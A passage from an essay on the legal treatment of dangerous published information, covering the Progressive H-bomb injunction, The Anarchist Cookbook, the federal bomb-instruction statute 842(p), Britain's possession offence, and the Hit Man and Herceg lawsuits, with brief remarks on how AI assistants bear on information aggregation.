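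Warren had more trouble with Justice Potter Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. Stewart would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk that other countries would get hydrogen bombs, or get them sooner. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked an idea that seems elementary in hindsight, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Saving a country a year could be very harmful, but it is hard to see how that harm would be immediate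 or certain. Warren still found that the government had met the test.

The severity of the possible harm seems to have decided the matter. Warren called his argument the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, the mistake could be corrected later, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would leave nobody with any rights to protect.

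This argument compares the worst outcomes without accounting for how likely they are. For the article to cause a nuclear attack, a government would have to want a hydrogen bomb, have the industry to build one, lack the ideas in the article, finish sooner because of them, and then use the weapon when it otherwise would not have. Warren did not estimate the probability of any of these steps. Wellerstein considers the length of this causal chain one of the main legal difficulties the case exposed. If a severe possible outcome were enough to justify a ban without any estimate of its probability, a judge could ban almost any text on nuclear physics.

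Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, believed the article would show that secrecy was ineffective. The details were the evidence for this, because without them readers would have to take Morland's word that he had found the secret.

Few people outside the magazine wanted to defend it. The Washington Post urged it to "forget about publishing", and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists wanted a settlement. Warren took up its suggestion and offered a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, who would try to agree on what to delete. The editors' lawyer replied that press freedom was not negotiable, according to *Judge, in landmark decision,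 bars article on H-bomb* (1979) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The federation had also warned that genetic engineering might raise the same conflict, as it did three decades later with the bird flu papers.

### The aggregation problem

The magazine's main defence was that the information was already available. Theodore Postol, a physicist at one of the Department of Energy's own laboratories, swore that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry. Warren instead believed Bethe, now the government's most important witness, who swore that the design was not in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programs knew it.

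But Warren also answered that, even if many of the facts were public, collecting them could be more dangerous than leaving them scattered across many sources. This is called the aggregation problem. Morland had to recognise which facts mattered, ask the right questions and guess correctly. Warren compared this with the work of G. I. Taylor, a physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine, which very few readers could have done. Warren found that public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but none correctly described the type the United States used.

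An accurate synthesis saves the reader the work of separating the right ideas from the wrong ones in scattered sources. It can therefore help considerably even if each fact in it provides almost no help by itself. Checking whether each fact is available elsewhere will miss this added help. AI assistants make the problem more common, because people often use them to combine scattered facts into a single answer.

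Goodale objected that "all 'invention'" combines facts in the public domain. If combining them was enough to create a secret, he argued, the government could suppress any original thinking about nuclear weapons. He pointed out that the government could have tried to stop a Princeton student's well-publicised thesis on how to make an atomic bomb. This is a strong objection to the law's breadth, but it does not show that a synthesis is harmless. Goodale also reasoned that if the article was as easy to write as it seemed, plenty of people around the world could write one, but the failures of Rathjens's students suggest that it was not so easy.

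### How the case collapsed

The government made Morland's synthesis much more useful by suing, because the suit showed readers that it was correct. In April 1979, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory warned a Senate subcommittee by letter that the government had tacitly confirmed that Morland's account was substantially right, a fact nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter after it had begun to circulate.

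Then Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The government admitted it had declassified two such reports by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three ideas that the government considered the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

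The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He refused on June 15, in a second opinion also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He held that an accidental release did not legally put the reports in the public domain, and the library had removed them as soon as someone discovered the error. Recent newspaper and magazine articles mentioned some of the ideas, but only vaguely and alongside others that might or might not matter, and only Morland had put all three together accurately.

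Warren admitted he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports. If they had, keeping the article from their governments would achieve little. The US government was supposed to bear a heavy burden in justifying a prior restraint, yet Warren resolved this uncertainty in its favour.

The defendants could not follow much of the argument. Morland and the editors had declined security clearances because they would have had to sign secrecy agreements. As a result, they could not attend the closed hearings, and their lawyers could not tell them what happened there. They were also barred from reading some of the decisions in their own case, as The Bulwark's *Do You Want to Know a Secret* (2023) recounts.

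Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, brought the case to an end. He had run a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, with victory going to the first person whose design the Department of Energy classified. In August, after seeing the Argonne letter, he wrote to a senator explaining how much he had worked out from public sources, and gave copies to several newspapers. The department declared his letter classified and obtained an order against The Daily Californian, a student newspaper in Berkeley. The Madison Press Connection printed Hansen's letter on September 16.

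The government then dropped its case, arguing that publication had made it moot. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the appeals on October 1, and The Progressive printed Morland's article in its November issue. Dropping the case also spared the government a possible defeat. Wellerstein writes that the appeals judges seemed to be leaning towards seeing the born-secret rule as possibly unconstitutional. The rule is still law, and officials last applied it in 2001, according to Secrecy News (2021), which calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

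### Futility and severity

The evidence suggests that suing was a poor way to protect information that other people could work out and were willing to print. The Bulwark goes further, treating the other disclosures as more proof that the secret was never much of one. But the design had stayed out of print for more than 25 years, largely because people who knew it kept quiet and editors cooperated, and Hansen's version, which he produced without seeing Morland's, was not as good. Although the injunction kept The Progressive from publishing for six months, the lawsuit drew attention to the secret, confirmed Morland's account and helped prompt Hansen's letter.

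Publication does not seem to have had the effect Warren feared. Wellerstein found that no new country developed hydrogen bombs during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. India claimed to have tested one in 1998. Wellerstein concluded that information was not the main obstacle, because a country also needed materials, experience with simpler nuclear weapons, skilled people and a large nuclear industry. The article may still have helped someone, since a government that saved some time by using it would have little reason to announce it.

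The U.S. Department of Justice told Congress in a 1997 report that it knew of no one who had used published instructions to build a device that produced a nuclear yield. It did know of about 117 threats since 1970 to detonate nuclear devices. About half included sketches, information or phrases taken from public material, which ranged from technical reference works to thrillers. Suppressing Morland's article would have done little to prevent such threats, because a novel could serve the same purpose.

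The case still supports the claim that severe enough harm can justify a prior restraint, but it carries little legal authority. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for classification decisions. However, it was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge who relied on written statements from experts who had not been cross-examined, and no higher court ever decided whether he was right.

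The principle is easier to defend than Warren's use of it. Even Alexander Bickel, who argued for the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case, told the Supreme Court that he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. Volokh's exception for harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague rests on the same idea. But the danger of publishing also depends on how much the information helps and how likely someone is to use it. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb still had to build an enormous industry after reading Morland's article. Warren's argument would have been much stronger if people could have built the weapon in a basement.

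## Bomb-making manuals and the laws written for them

Since 1971, the best-known American book on how to build an ordinary bomb at home has been *The Anarchist Cookbook*. William Powell compiled it when he was 19. Newsday's *William Powell, author of The Anarchist Cookbook* reports that he worked in the New York Public Library, using declassified military documents, army field guides and insurrectionist pamphlets. The book also covers booby traps, drugs, sabotage, surveillance and hand-to-hand fighting.

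Powell was angry about the Vietnam War and wanted ordinary Americans to be able to fight their government. His foreword offered the book to the "silent majority" for the day when the "fascists in power" turned to repression. Peter Bergman, who wrote the preface, told reporters that the book was not a call to action and would mainly interest "the square guy who wants to know what is going on". The book therefore had two stated audiences, future fighters and curious readers, and a prosecutor working under an intent standard would have had to prove which one its makers had in mind.

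### The publisher and the FBI

Powell offered the manuscript to more than 30 publishers before Lyle Stuart accepted it. In *America's most controversial publisher*, Sohn quotes Stuart calling himself "a First Amendment fanatic" who felt that Americans should have a right to read anything. In a January 1971 interview, a copy of which is in the file that the FBI released in 2011, Stuart admitted that many of his staff thought the book too dangerous to print. He said the final decision had been his, and he argued that the book could save lives. The year before, members of the Weathermen, a militant left-wing group, had blown themselves up while making bombs in a New York town house, and Stuart thought they would have survived if they had read it. But they had been planning to bomb a dance at an army base, and with better instructions they might have lived to kill people there.

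Alarmed members of the public wrote about *The Anarchist Cookbook* to J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, who replied that the bureau had no control over what the mass media published. The FBI's laboratory reviewed the book and found little new in it. Its examiners thought the material was mostly accurate but oversimplified, and that some of the explosives instructions were incomplete enough to endanger anyone who followed them. Reason's *The FBI on The Anarchist Cookbook* quotes a memo in which another official called the book one of the "crudest, low-brow, paranoiac writing efforts ever attempted".

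The FBI asked the Justice Department whether publishing the book was a crime. Robert Mardian, who ran the department's internal security division, wanted to know whether Powell, or anyone acting for him, had urged people to use the information for specific unlawful purposes. Agents found no evidence of this. They learned that radicals had set off stink bombs and fireworks at a press conference Powell held, and had accused him of making money out of the revolution. An informant at his college in Vermont knew of nobody there who had used the book or encouraged others to. The FBI concluded that the book did not incite forcible resistance to the law and that the bureau could not act.

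Some officials still looked for other responses. The FBI's representative in Copenhagen asked whether the bureau was trying to get the names of foreign buyers from the publisher, much as Treasury agents had asked librarians for the names of borrowers the year before. Other officials wanted to warn police forces through the FBI's law enforcement bulletin. Headquarters staff objected that Powell and Stuart would use the mention to sell more copies, the kind of risk Bostrom later called an attention hazard. They suggested a less prominent bulletin for police instructors instead.

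Booksellers faced pressure both to reject the book and to stock it. The president of Powell's college made its bookshop return all 12 copies it had ordered. A manager at the Harvard Cooperative Society told agents that his shop stocked the book only reluctantly, after callers threatened to publicise its refusal.

Powell later wanted the book withdrawn. He became an Anglican in 1976 and spent most of his career as a teacher abroad. In a letter reproduced in the *Anarchist Cookbook FAQ*, he called the book "misguided and potentially dangerous" and explained that the publisher had refused to withdraw it because the copyright belonged to the publisher. According to *William Powell, author who later renounced his notorious volume The Anarchist Cookbook* (Bangor Daily News, 2017), from 2000 he used a note on the book's Amazon page to reject its central idea, that violence is an acceptable means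 of political change.

In 1991 Steven Schragis bought Stuart's company and dropped the book, the only one of about 2,000 titles he stopped publishing. He thought it had no social purpose that justified keeping it in print. Another publisher later acquired the rights, and total sales had passed two million by 2016, the year Powell died. Copies and imitations had been circulating online since the early 1990s, so by then neither the author nor any one publisher could have withdrawn it.

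### The Justice Department's evidence

In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Within hours someone had posted on the internet instructions for a similar bomb. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to spread such instructions intending or knowing that someone would use them for crime. The Senate approved her amendment, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with an order for a study, which the U.S. Department of Justice delivered in April 1997.

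In a quick search of the Library of Congress, the department's researchers found at least 50 publications devoted largely to making bombs and other weapons, all open to any visitor. A single website listed more than 110 texts. Some of the most useful works were respectable, such as a blasting manual from the U.S. Bureau of Mines and a guide to explosives for Australian road builders. The report named many titles and quoted from some of the manuals. The department had considered whether this would help bombers, and decided that the material was already so easy to get that the report would add no risk.

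They also collected evidence that criminals used what they read. Between 1985 and June 1996, police investigating at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered bomb-making literature that suspects had taken from the internet. A man who owned a copy of the *Cookbook* murdered a federal judge, Robert Vance, with a mail bomb. People connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had manuals copied from American books. A suspect in Kansas admitted building devices from a description in a Reader's Digest article about the hunt for Vance's killer. A law aimed at bomb manuals would probably not have covered that article, because Reader's Digest is a general-interest magazine.

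Some readers hurt themselves too. In August 1996 two boys in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, were badly burned while trying out something they had found online. Another reader complained in an internet discussion group that following the instructions had nearly blown his arms off.

This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the instructions. A bomber who had a manual in his house probably read it, but he might have built the bomb anyway. Thirty-four cases in eleven and a half years is also only about three a year, although the public internet hardly existed for much of that time. An FBI survey found that bombings became almost four times as frequent between 1984 and 1994, but the department admitted that it had no data on how much of the increase, if any, happened because instructions were easier to get.

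The department still expected published instructions to play a significant role in future attacks, even though it had found that they were widely available. Both could be true, because published instructions as a whole may help would-be bombers a good deal even if removing any single book would make almost no difference. The availability argument is a strong defence of one publisher, but it doesn't show that all the publishers together do no harm.

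### What existing law missed

Suppose an explosives instructor shows a student how to build a bomb, hoping the student will use it on a courthouse, and the police arrest the student before the attack. The instructor has not aided and abetted a bombing, because the federal aiding-and-abetting law applies only if someone commits the crime. He has not joined a conspiracy unless he and the student agreed that the bombing would happen. The solicitation law applies only if he urged or induced the student to bomb the courthouse and there is strong surrounding evidence that he meant it.

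Now suppose the instructor doesn't want the courthouse destroyed, but hears the plan and teaches the student anyway because he is paid for the lesson. Prosecutors would struggle to convict him even if the bombing took place. Courts had held that a supplier who knows about a customer's crime but is indifferent to it has not agreed to it, and aiding and abetting requires the helper to share the criminal's purpose. Feinstein and Senator Joe Biden wanted the law to cover both situations.

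Two narrower laws could sometimes fill the gap. One prohibited teaching people to use explosives in a civil disorder, but the law defined that as a public disturbance involving at least three people, and the department found only two reported decisions under it. The other, passed in 1996, prohibited material support for a list of terrorist crimes, but the department doubted that courts would treat a manual as material support.

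### Speech and speech acts

Any new law also had to comply with the First Amendment. The department's lawyers distinguished between publishing information and what they called "speech acts", where the speech is itself part of a crime. The right to free speech does not protect a lookout who warns burglars that someone is coming, or an accomplice who tells a robber the combination of a safe, even though both have only spoken.

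Their most useful example was an architecture professor who hands out a bank's floor plan. Giving it to students is lawful teaching, but a professor who gives it to robbers to help them becomes an accomplice if they carry out the robbery, even if the plan came from a textbook or city hall.

The argument that information is already available elsewhere matters much more for general publication than for tailored help. The department thought the government almost certainly couldn't ban bomb manuals outright, partly because equivalent information would remain in encyclopedias and government handbooks that Congress had no intention of banning. But someone who helps a particular criminal can't escape liability by showing that the criminal could have looked up the information. This makes sense, because the helper has chosen the relevant facts for someone with a plan.

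The hardest case was a publisher who hopes that unknown readers will commit crimes. The department conceded that such a publisher's text is not necessarily more dangerous than an identical one published with good motives, which is a difficulty for any standard based on intent. It still thought the First Amendment allowed punishment if prosecutors proved the publisher's criminal purpose beyond reasonable doubt, using evidence such as aims stated in the text or advertising directed at criminals. It believed the trial judge in the lawsuit over *Hit Man*, a murder manual, had been wrong to protect the publisher regardless of intent.

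### Section 842(p)

The Senate approved the bill again in 1996 and 1997, but negotiators removed it both times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Congress passed it in 1999, and it became section 842(p) of title 18 of the U.S. Code.

The section creates two crimes. Both involve teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about this by any means. They differ in the state of mind that prosecutors must prove:

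- **Intent, 842(p)(2)(A).** The person intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence, or to further one. The prosecution need not identify a recipient.
- **Knowledge, 842(p)(2)(B).** The person gives the information to someone, knowing that this recipient intends to use it for a federal crime of violence.

Neither crime requires a bombing to take place. The maximum sentence is 20 years, and the section applies to companies as well as individuals.

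The wording of the knowledge prong fixed a problem in Feinstein's original version, which covered anyone who knew that the information *would* be used for crime. Courts usually take knowledge of a future event to mean practical certainty, and almost nobody can be certain that a stranger will go through with a bombing. The department therefore suggested basing the test on what the supplier knew about the recipient's intention at the time. It thought that awareness of a high probability that the recipient intended a crime would be enough, and that a supplier would normally have this awareness if the recipient had announced a criminal plan.

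The department also considered a looser test, under which a supplier would be liable for having "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient would use the information for crime. It advised against this because publishers might hold back legitimate books after learning that a few suspicious people were among their readers. A librarian who merely found Hauptman shifty would be safe under the knowledge prong but might have risked liability under the looser test.

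The department's proposal covered any federal crime and many state ones, but Congress limited the final law to federal crimes of violence. That limit could exclude the expert who tells a friend how to demolish his former wife's house. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the federal arson law does not cover an owner-occupied home not used for business. Unless prosecutors could find another federal crime in the friend's plan, they would have to rely on state law.

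Prosecutors have used section 842(p) against different kinds of speech. Sherman Austin, a young Californian anarchist, ran a website that carried a bomb-making guide, which he said someone else had written. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year in prison in 2003. Rod Coronado, an animal rights activist with a conviction for arson, gave a talk in San Diego the same year. When an audience member asked how he had made the device he used in the arson, he explained. The jury at his trial deadlocked, and he later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day. Jarrett Smith, a soldier in Kansas, sent bomb-making instructions to an undercover FBI agent who had talked about attacking a politician in Texas. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two and a half years in 2020.

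Smith's case is the easiest to justify, because he was answering a person who seemed to have a target. Intent can be hard to prove when a speaker answers a question in front of a crowd, as Coronado's case shows. Austin's case is the closest to general publication, but he pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether the First Amendment protected him.

Section 842(p) remains in force in 2026, though other rulings have affected its scope. Federal law used to define a crime of violence as either a crime that has the use, attempted use or threat of force as an element, or a serious crime that by its nature carries a substantial risk of force. The Supreme Court found the second definition unconstitutionally vague in a 2018 immigration case and rejected a nearly identical clause in a firearms law in 2019, so prosecutors can now safely rely only on the first. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023),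 the Court said that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act is unprotected. This helps prosecutors when a speaker has a specific crime in mind, but does not settle the case of a publisher who merely hopes some reader will commit one.

### Owning the manual

Americans can lawfully buy and keep *The Anarchist Cookbook*, but owning it can count against them if the police suspect them of a crime. Breinholt (2018), in *Books as Contraband*, could not find an American court opinion that objected to police seizing the book during a search. Courts are stricter about letting prosecutors show it to a jury. One appeals court allowed prosecutors to use its construction plans against a man who said he had followed them to convert a gun. Another overturned a man's conviction for possessing stolen explosives because the book had been used as evidence, though his intentions were irrelevant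 to the charge and the book was likely to inflame the jury.

Owning the book can also look like a warning sign in hindsight. Barbara McGinty, an assistant principal at a Kentucky high school, confiscated a copy from Michael Carneal, aged 14, who had been selling it to other pupils at a dollar a page. In December 1997, Carneal shot and killed three pupils at the school. The victims' parents sued McGinty, among others, for missing the signs. The courts dismissed the claim against her because she had official immunity, so they did not have to decide how much a teacher should infer from a book.

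Breinholt, who teaches a law course on prosecuting terrorists, thinks the *Cookbook* helps criminals and deserves special treatment from the police. But he would have preferred well-known left-wing writers to denounce it when it appeared. That might have discredited Powell's politics, but it would not have made the instructions less useful.

In Britain, possession itself can be a crime under section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*. In *R v G* and *R v J* (2009), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, explained how the offence works. G, who had paranoid schizophrenia, collected information about explosives and drew a map of an army reserve centre while in custody for unrelated offences. He said he did it to annoy the prison staff.

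The judges held that the prosecution must prove that the defendant had the document, knew he had it and knew what kind of information it contained. The information must by its nature be designed to give practical help to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A bomb manual meets this test, but a train timetable doesn't, even though a terrorist might find one useful.

Once there is some evidence of a reasonable excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Lords held that the excuse must be objectively reasonable, and that a purpose unconnected with terrorism isn't enough. G's wish to provoke prison officers could not qualify, however his illness affected his thinking.

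This leaves a lot to the jury. Joshua Walker had fought in Syria with a Kurdish militia against Islamic State. When he returned to Britain, police found part of the *Cookbook* in his student accommodation. He said he had printed it for a role-playing game run by a university society, and a jury acquitted him in 2017. Oliver Bel, a Cambridge mathematics graduate, said he had the same book for academic research. He had also posted racist and antisemitic comments online and written about going on a killing spree. He was convicted and jailed in 2021.

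The two verdicts are easy to understand, but they suggest that a reader's intent still matters when a jury judges his excuse. The prosecution need not prove that he planned violence, but jurors deciding whether to believe him will naturally consider what he has said and done. An innocent reader with no good explanation, or with an unpleasant history online, is at much greater risk than he would be in the United States.

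Section 58 lets the police intervene before an attack, but only if they know about the document. In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Police then found an al-Qaeda training manual among his files, and in January 2025 he pleaded guilty to possessing it as well as to the murders. Section 58 applied even though investigators had not identified a terrorist motive. Two months later Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, recommended a new offence of preparing a mass killing, whatever the motive, which would require prosecutors to prove what a suspect was planning.

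## The murder manual: Rice v. Paladin Enterprises

In May 1999 the insurer of Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher in Boulder, Colorado, agreed to pay millions of dollars to the families of three people murdered by one of Paladin's readers. The book was *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a guide to contract killing. Lawyers in the case said that no American book publisher had been financially liable for a reader's crime before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of 'Hit Man' Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*. The Justice Department's lawyers had struggled most with the case of a publisher who hopes that unknown readers will commit crimes. Paladin conceded, for the sake of argument, that it had hoped for this, which gave the courts an unusually clear example of that case.

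### The murders and the concessions

Lawrence Horn, a sound engineer in Hollywood, believed he would inherit about $2 million if his former wife and their son both died. The son, Trevor, was eight and quadriplegic, and the money came from a malpractice settlement. Horn hired James Perry, of Detroit, to kill them. On March 3, 1993, Perry broke into Mildred Horn's home in Silver Spring, Maryland, and murdered her, Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Juries convicted both men.

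Police found a copy of *Hit Man* in Perry's apartment. He had ordered it from a Paladin catalogue in January 1992, along with a book on silencers, as Hauprich recounts in *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment*. The victims' families sued Paladin for wrongful death, claiming that it had aided and abetted the murders. They listed many ways Perry's conduct matched the manual, from how he found his client to how he tried to hide the evidence. The matches are good evidence that Perry used the book but weaker evidence of uplift, because a man who had decided to kill for money might have managed it without a manual.

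The courts never had to examine that question, because Paladin conceded the point. The publisher asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that the First Amendment protected it whatever its motives. To isolate the constitutional question, it signed a joint statement of facts with the families. It agreed that its marketing was meant to attract and assist criminals, that it both intended and knew that criminals would use the book to plan and carry out murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. Paladin would therefore be liable under Maryland law unless the Constitution gave it a complete defence.

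These concessions applied only to the motion, so Paladin could still contest all of them at trial. In the meantime, it could also argue that its words were not aimed at causing imminent crime. The strategy made some sense because *Brandenburg* protects a speaker who wants people to break the law at some indefinite later date. If that test applied to a manual, Paladin could admit to the worst motives and still win. Hauprich suspected that arrogance also played a part, and the appeals court later wrote of "almost taunting defiance".

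### Why the trial judge dismissed the case

The strategy worked at first, and in August 1996 the federal trial court in Maryland applied *Brandenburg* and dismissed the suit. *Hit Man* (Akselrud, 1999), a law review note defending that result, sets out the judge's reasoning. Paladin would have lost its protection only if it had intended Perry to murder the family immediately. Perry waited more than a year after ordering the book, and the judge found no command to act in it. He called the book morally repugnant but classed it as abstract teaching.

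The judge also thought the book was unlikely to produce imminent crime. Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies in ten years, and only one buyer was known to have used it to kill. He gave weight to two printed warnings as well, including a statement on the back cover that the contents were for information only.

The sales figure is fair evidence about the base rate of misuse. But the judge's reasoning about imminence would give a publisher more protection the longer a killer studied its manual before acting.

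### Why the Fourth Circuit reversed

The families appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, which ruled for them in 1997. In the court's opinion, which Gillman and colleagues reprint in part, Judge J. Michael Luttig first explained why advocacy is protected. People must be free to condemn the law, and even to urge others to break it, because that freedom protects against bad laws and bad governments. Luttig saw no such criticism in *Hit Man*, which taught techniques, and he thought the Supreme Court had deliberately left such teaching outside *Brandenburg*'s protection.

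He then argued that a person can aid and abet a crime entirely through words. His closest precedent was *United States v. Barnett* (1982), about a man who sold instructions by mail for making the drug PCP. Police arrested a customer who was using them, and the Ninth Circuit held that the seller could not escape an aiding and abetting charge just because he had used print. Luttig thought the same principle allowed a state to make a publisher pay damages. He also relied on the Justice Department's analysis of speech acts.

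Luttig wrote that the manual was so detailed that "it is as if the instructor were literally present" at the crime. This overstates how much a published book resembles tailored help. An instructor in the room could have answered Perry's questions and corrected his mistakes, whereas Perry had a fixed text that thousands of other people also owned.

The court focused on the publisher's purpose rather than its knowledge. Luttig accepted that the First Amendment may bar damages against a publisher who merely foresaw, or even knew, that someone could misuse the information, because the threat of damages would lead publishers to hold back useful and innocent works. But he held that a publisher who acts for the purpose of assisting crime cannot escape liability by selling to a wide audience. If selling widely were a defense, he argued, someone could publish plans for assassinating the president,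 openly admit wanting a reader to use them, and face no consequences.

Paladin's concessions settled the question of purpose for the appeal, but Luttig added that a jury could infer the same purpose without them, from the book itself and the way Paladin promoted it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), he described the book as "effectively targeted exclusively to criminals", even though anyone could buy it.

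This is hard to accept as a description of the readers. Nobody in the case had linked *Hit Man* to another killing, so nearly all of its 13,000 buyers presumably wanted it for something other than contract murder. Paladin's owner, Peder Lund, said he had published it as fantasy and entertainment, and he could have told a jury that a company could not survive by selling to hit men. However, a publisher can entertain most of its readers and still want to help the few who are serious. The intent standard depends on what the publisher wanted, so Lund's argument would have been useful evidence but would not have settled the question.

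### News, films and novels

Fifteen media companies and associations supported Paladin in court, fearing that publishers and broadcasters would become liable whenever someone imitated a crime from a film or a news story. Luttig replied that in such copycat cases the publisher almost never intends to assist a crime, and the work gives a jury no basis for thinking otherwise. He assumed that news reporting could never lead to liability for aiding and abetting, however explicit it was. He also expected that most books, films and songs would have such an obvious lawful purpose that a jury could not infer criminal intent.

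Martin Garbus, a publishing lawyer, was not reassured. He told *Publishers Weekly*, in *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999), that many books contain the same kind of information, including Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, and that it was nonsense to think *Hit Man* held any secrets. His first point is mostly an objection to a broader rule than the one Luttig adopted. Capote wrote a literary account of a real murder, and no sensible jury would infer that he wanted to train murderers. His second point is the availability argument, which carries less weight when the supplier wants to help a killer.

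According to the Free Speech Center's *Hit Man Manual*, some people believe the book's pseudonymous author was a Florida woman who originally wrote it as a crime novel. Under the exemption for fiction, Paladin would probably have owed the families nothing if it had published her novel with the same technical detail, even if Perry had learned just as much from it.

### The settlement

The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998, which doesn't mean the justices agreed with the lower court. The Fourth Circuit's ruling remained binding on federal trial courts in the circuit's five states and was only persuasive elsewhere. The ruling sent the case back for trial without finding Paladin liable, and at that trial the families would have had to prove what Paladin had conceded.

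That trial never took place. Jury proceedings were due to begin on a Monday in May 1999, a month after two students murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado. Paladin's lawyers asked for a delay because of the shootings, but the judge refused. On the Friday before, the parties announced a settlement. Publishers Weekly reported a rumoured figure of around $5 million. Paladin also agreed to stop selling the book and to give money to two charities that the families chose.

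Paladin said that its insurer chose to settle because settling was cheaper than a trial and further appeals, and that Paladin had no say. Lund had wanted to keep fighting, and told Westword, in *Off Limits*, that people have a right to read any book, whether or not they like what is in it. The payment therefore reflects what an insurer feared from a jury in the month after Columbine, and is weak evidence of whether Paladin would have lost. It may have been a more effective warning to other publishers than the ruling, since an insurer that expects expensive lawsuits can refuse to cover a book or charge more to cover it.

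The text stayed in circulation after the book was withdrawn. A few years later, Eugene Volokh said in a talk at Harvard that a Google search turned up about eight copies, according to the Berkman Center's summary, *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech*.

### A fatal magazine article and a mushroom guide

Publishers had won nearly all the earlier lawsuits over harm to readers or their victims. In 1981 Hustler, a pornographic magazine, printed an article about a sexual practice that often kills. Troy D., aged 14, tried it after reading the article and died. A jury awarded his mother and the friend who found his body a total of $182,000. The Fifth Circuit overturned the award in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987).

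The Fifth Circuit found that no fair reading could treat the article as advocating the practice, let alone inciting anyone to try it. The article warned readers at least ten times that they could die, beginning with an editor's note telling them not to attempt it. Paladin's disclaimer, that its murder manual was for information only, is weak by comparison. The court also doubted that *Brandenburg* was the right test, because incitement law grew out of worries about excited crowds, and Troy was reading alone.

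Troy's mother also argued for a weaker test for speech that was not political and had caused real harm. The court refused, reasoning that if carelessly publishing a dangerous idea were enough for liability, an article on hang-gliding could lead to damages as easily as one on crack cocaine. Judge Edith Jones agreed with the result only because the plaintiffs had not appealed the dismissal of their other claims, including negligence.

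Akselrud believed that *Herceg* and *Rice* conflicted and that the Supreme Court should have resolved the conflict. The conflict seems smaller than he suggested. Nobody had shown that Hustler wanted a boy to die, so Luttig's intent standard would also have protected the magazine. The two courts disagreed on whether *Brandenburg* applies to cases about instructions, but that disagreement would not have changed either result.

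Plaintiffs did win one notable case in California. A radio station popular with teenagers offered prize money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two young listeners racing to reach him caused the death of another motorist. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the state's Supreme Court upheld negligence damages against the station and dismissed its free speech defence in a few words. The Fifth Circuit distinguished that case partly because the broadcast was only a promotion for the station. The station had also created the race, so the case is a poor guide to liability for supplying facts.

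Publishers won their other important victory in a case about *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Two enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on the book to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought copies from a British publisher but had neither written nor edited the book, according to LexPlug's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*.

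Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes even if the seller was careful. The Ninth Circuit held in 1991 that this rule covers the paper and binding of a book but not the ideas in it. The plaintiffs proposed applying it only to how-to books about dangerous activities. The judges rejected that proposal, reasoning that ideas are so often connected with action that courts could not separate these books from others.

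The negligence claim also failed, because the court held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. Putnam did not have to print a warning either, since it could not have known what to warn about without checking those facts.

The judges left open the possibility that some information could be a product. Other courts had applied product liability to aeronautical charts, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that a chart is like a compass, since a pilot uses both as tools. It compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It also said that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. Whether software is a product has come up again in lawsuits against AI companies.

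*Winter* was about false information, but a bomb manual is most harmful when it is accurate, so it is hard to call it defective. The case still matters here because it closed off the easiest route to damages, which would not have required plaintiffs to prove anything about the publisher's state of mind. It also rests on the publisher's distance from the text. Putnam could say that it was passing on someone else's work, a defence that would be less convincing from a company whose own system had composed the advice.

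### Volokh's case against relying on intent

Volokh thought courts and commentators had focused too narrowly on *Hit Man*. He grouped it with other "crime-facilitating speech", which he defined as any communication that, intentionally or not, provides information making it easier or safer to commit crimes, other legal wrongs, acts of war or suicide, or to get away with them. His 16 groups of examples range from bomb textbooks to a driver who flashes his headlights to warn others of a speed trap. He proposed testing any new rule against all of them.

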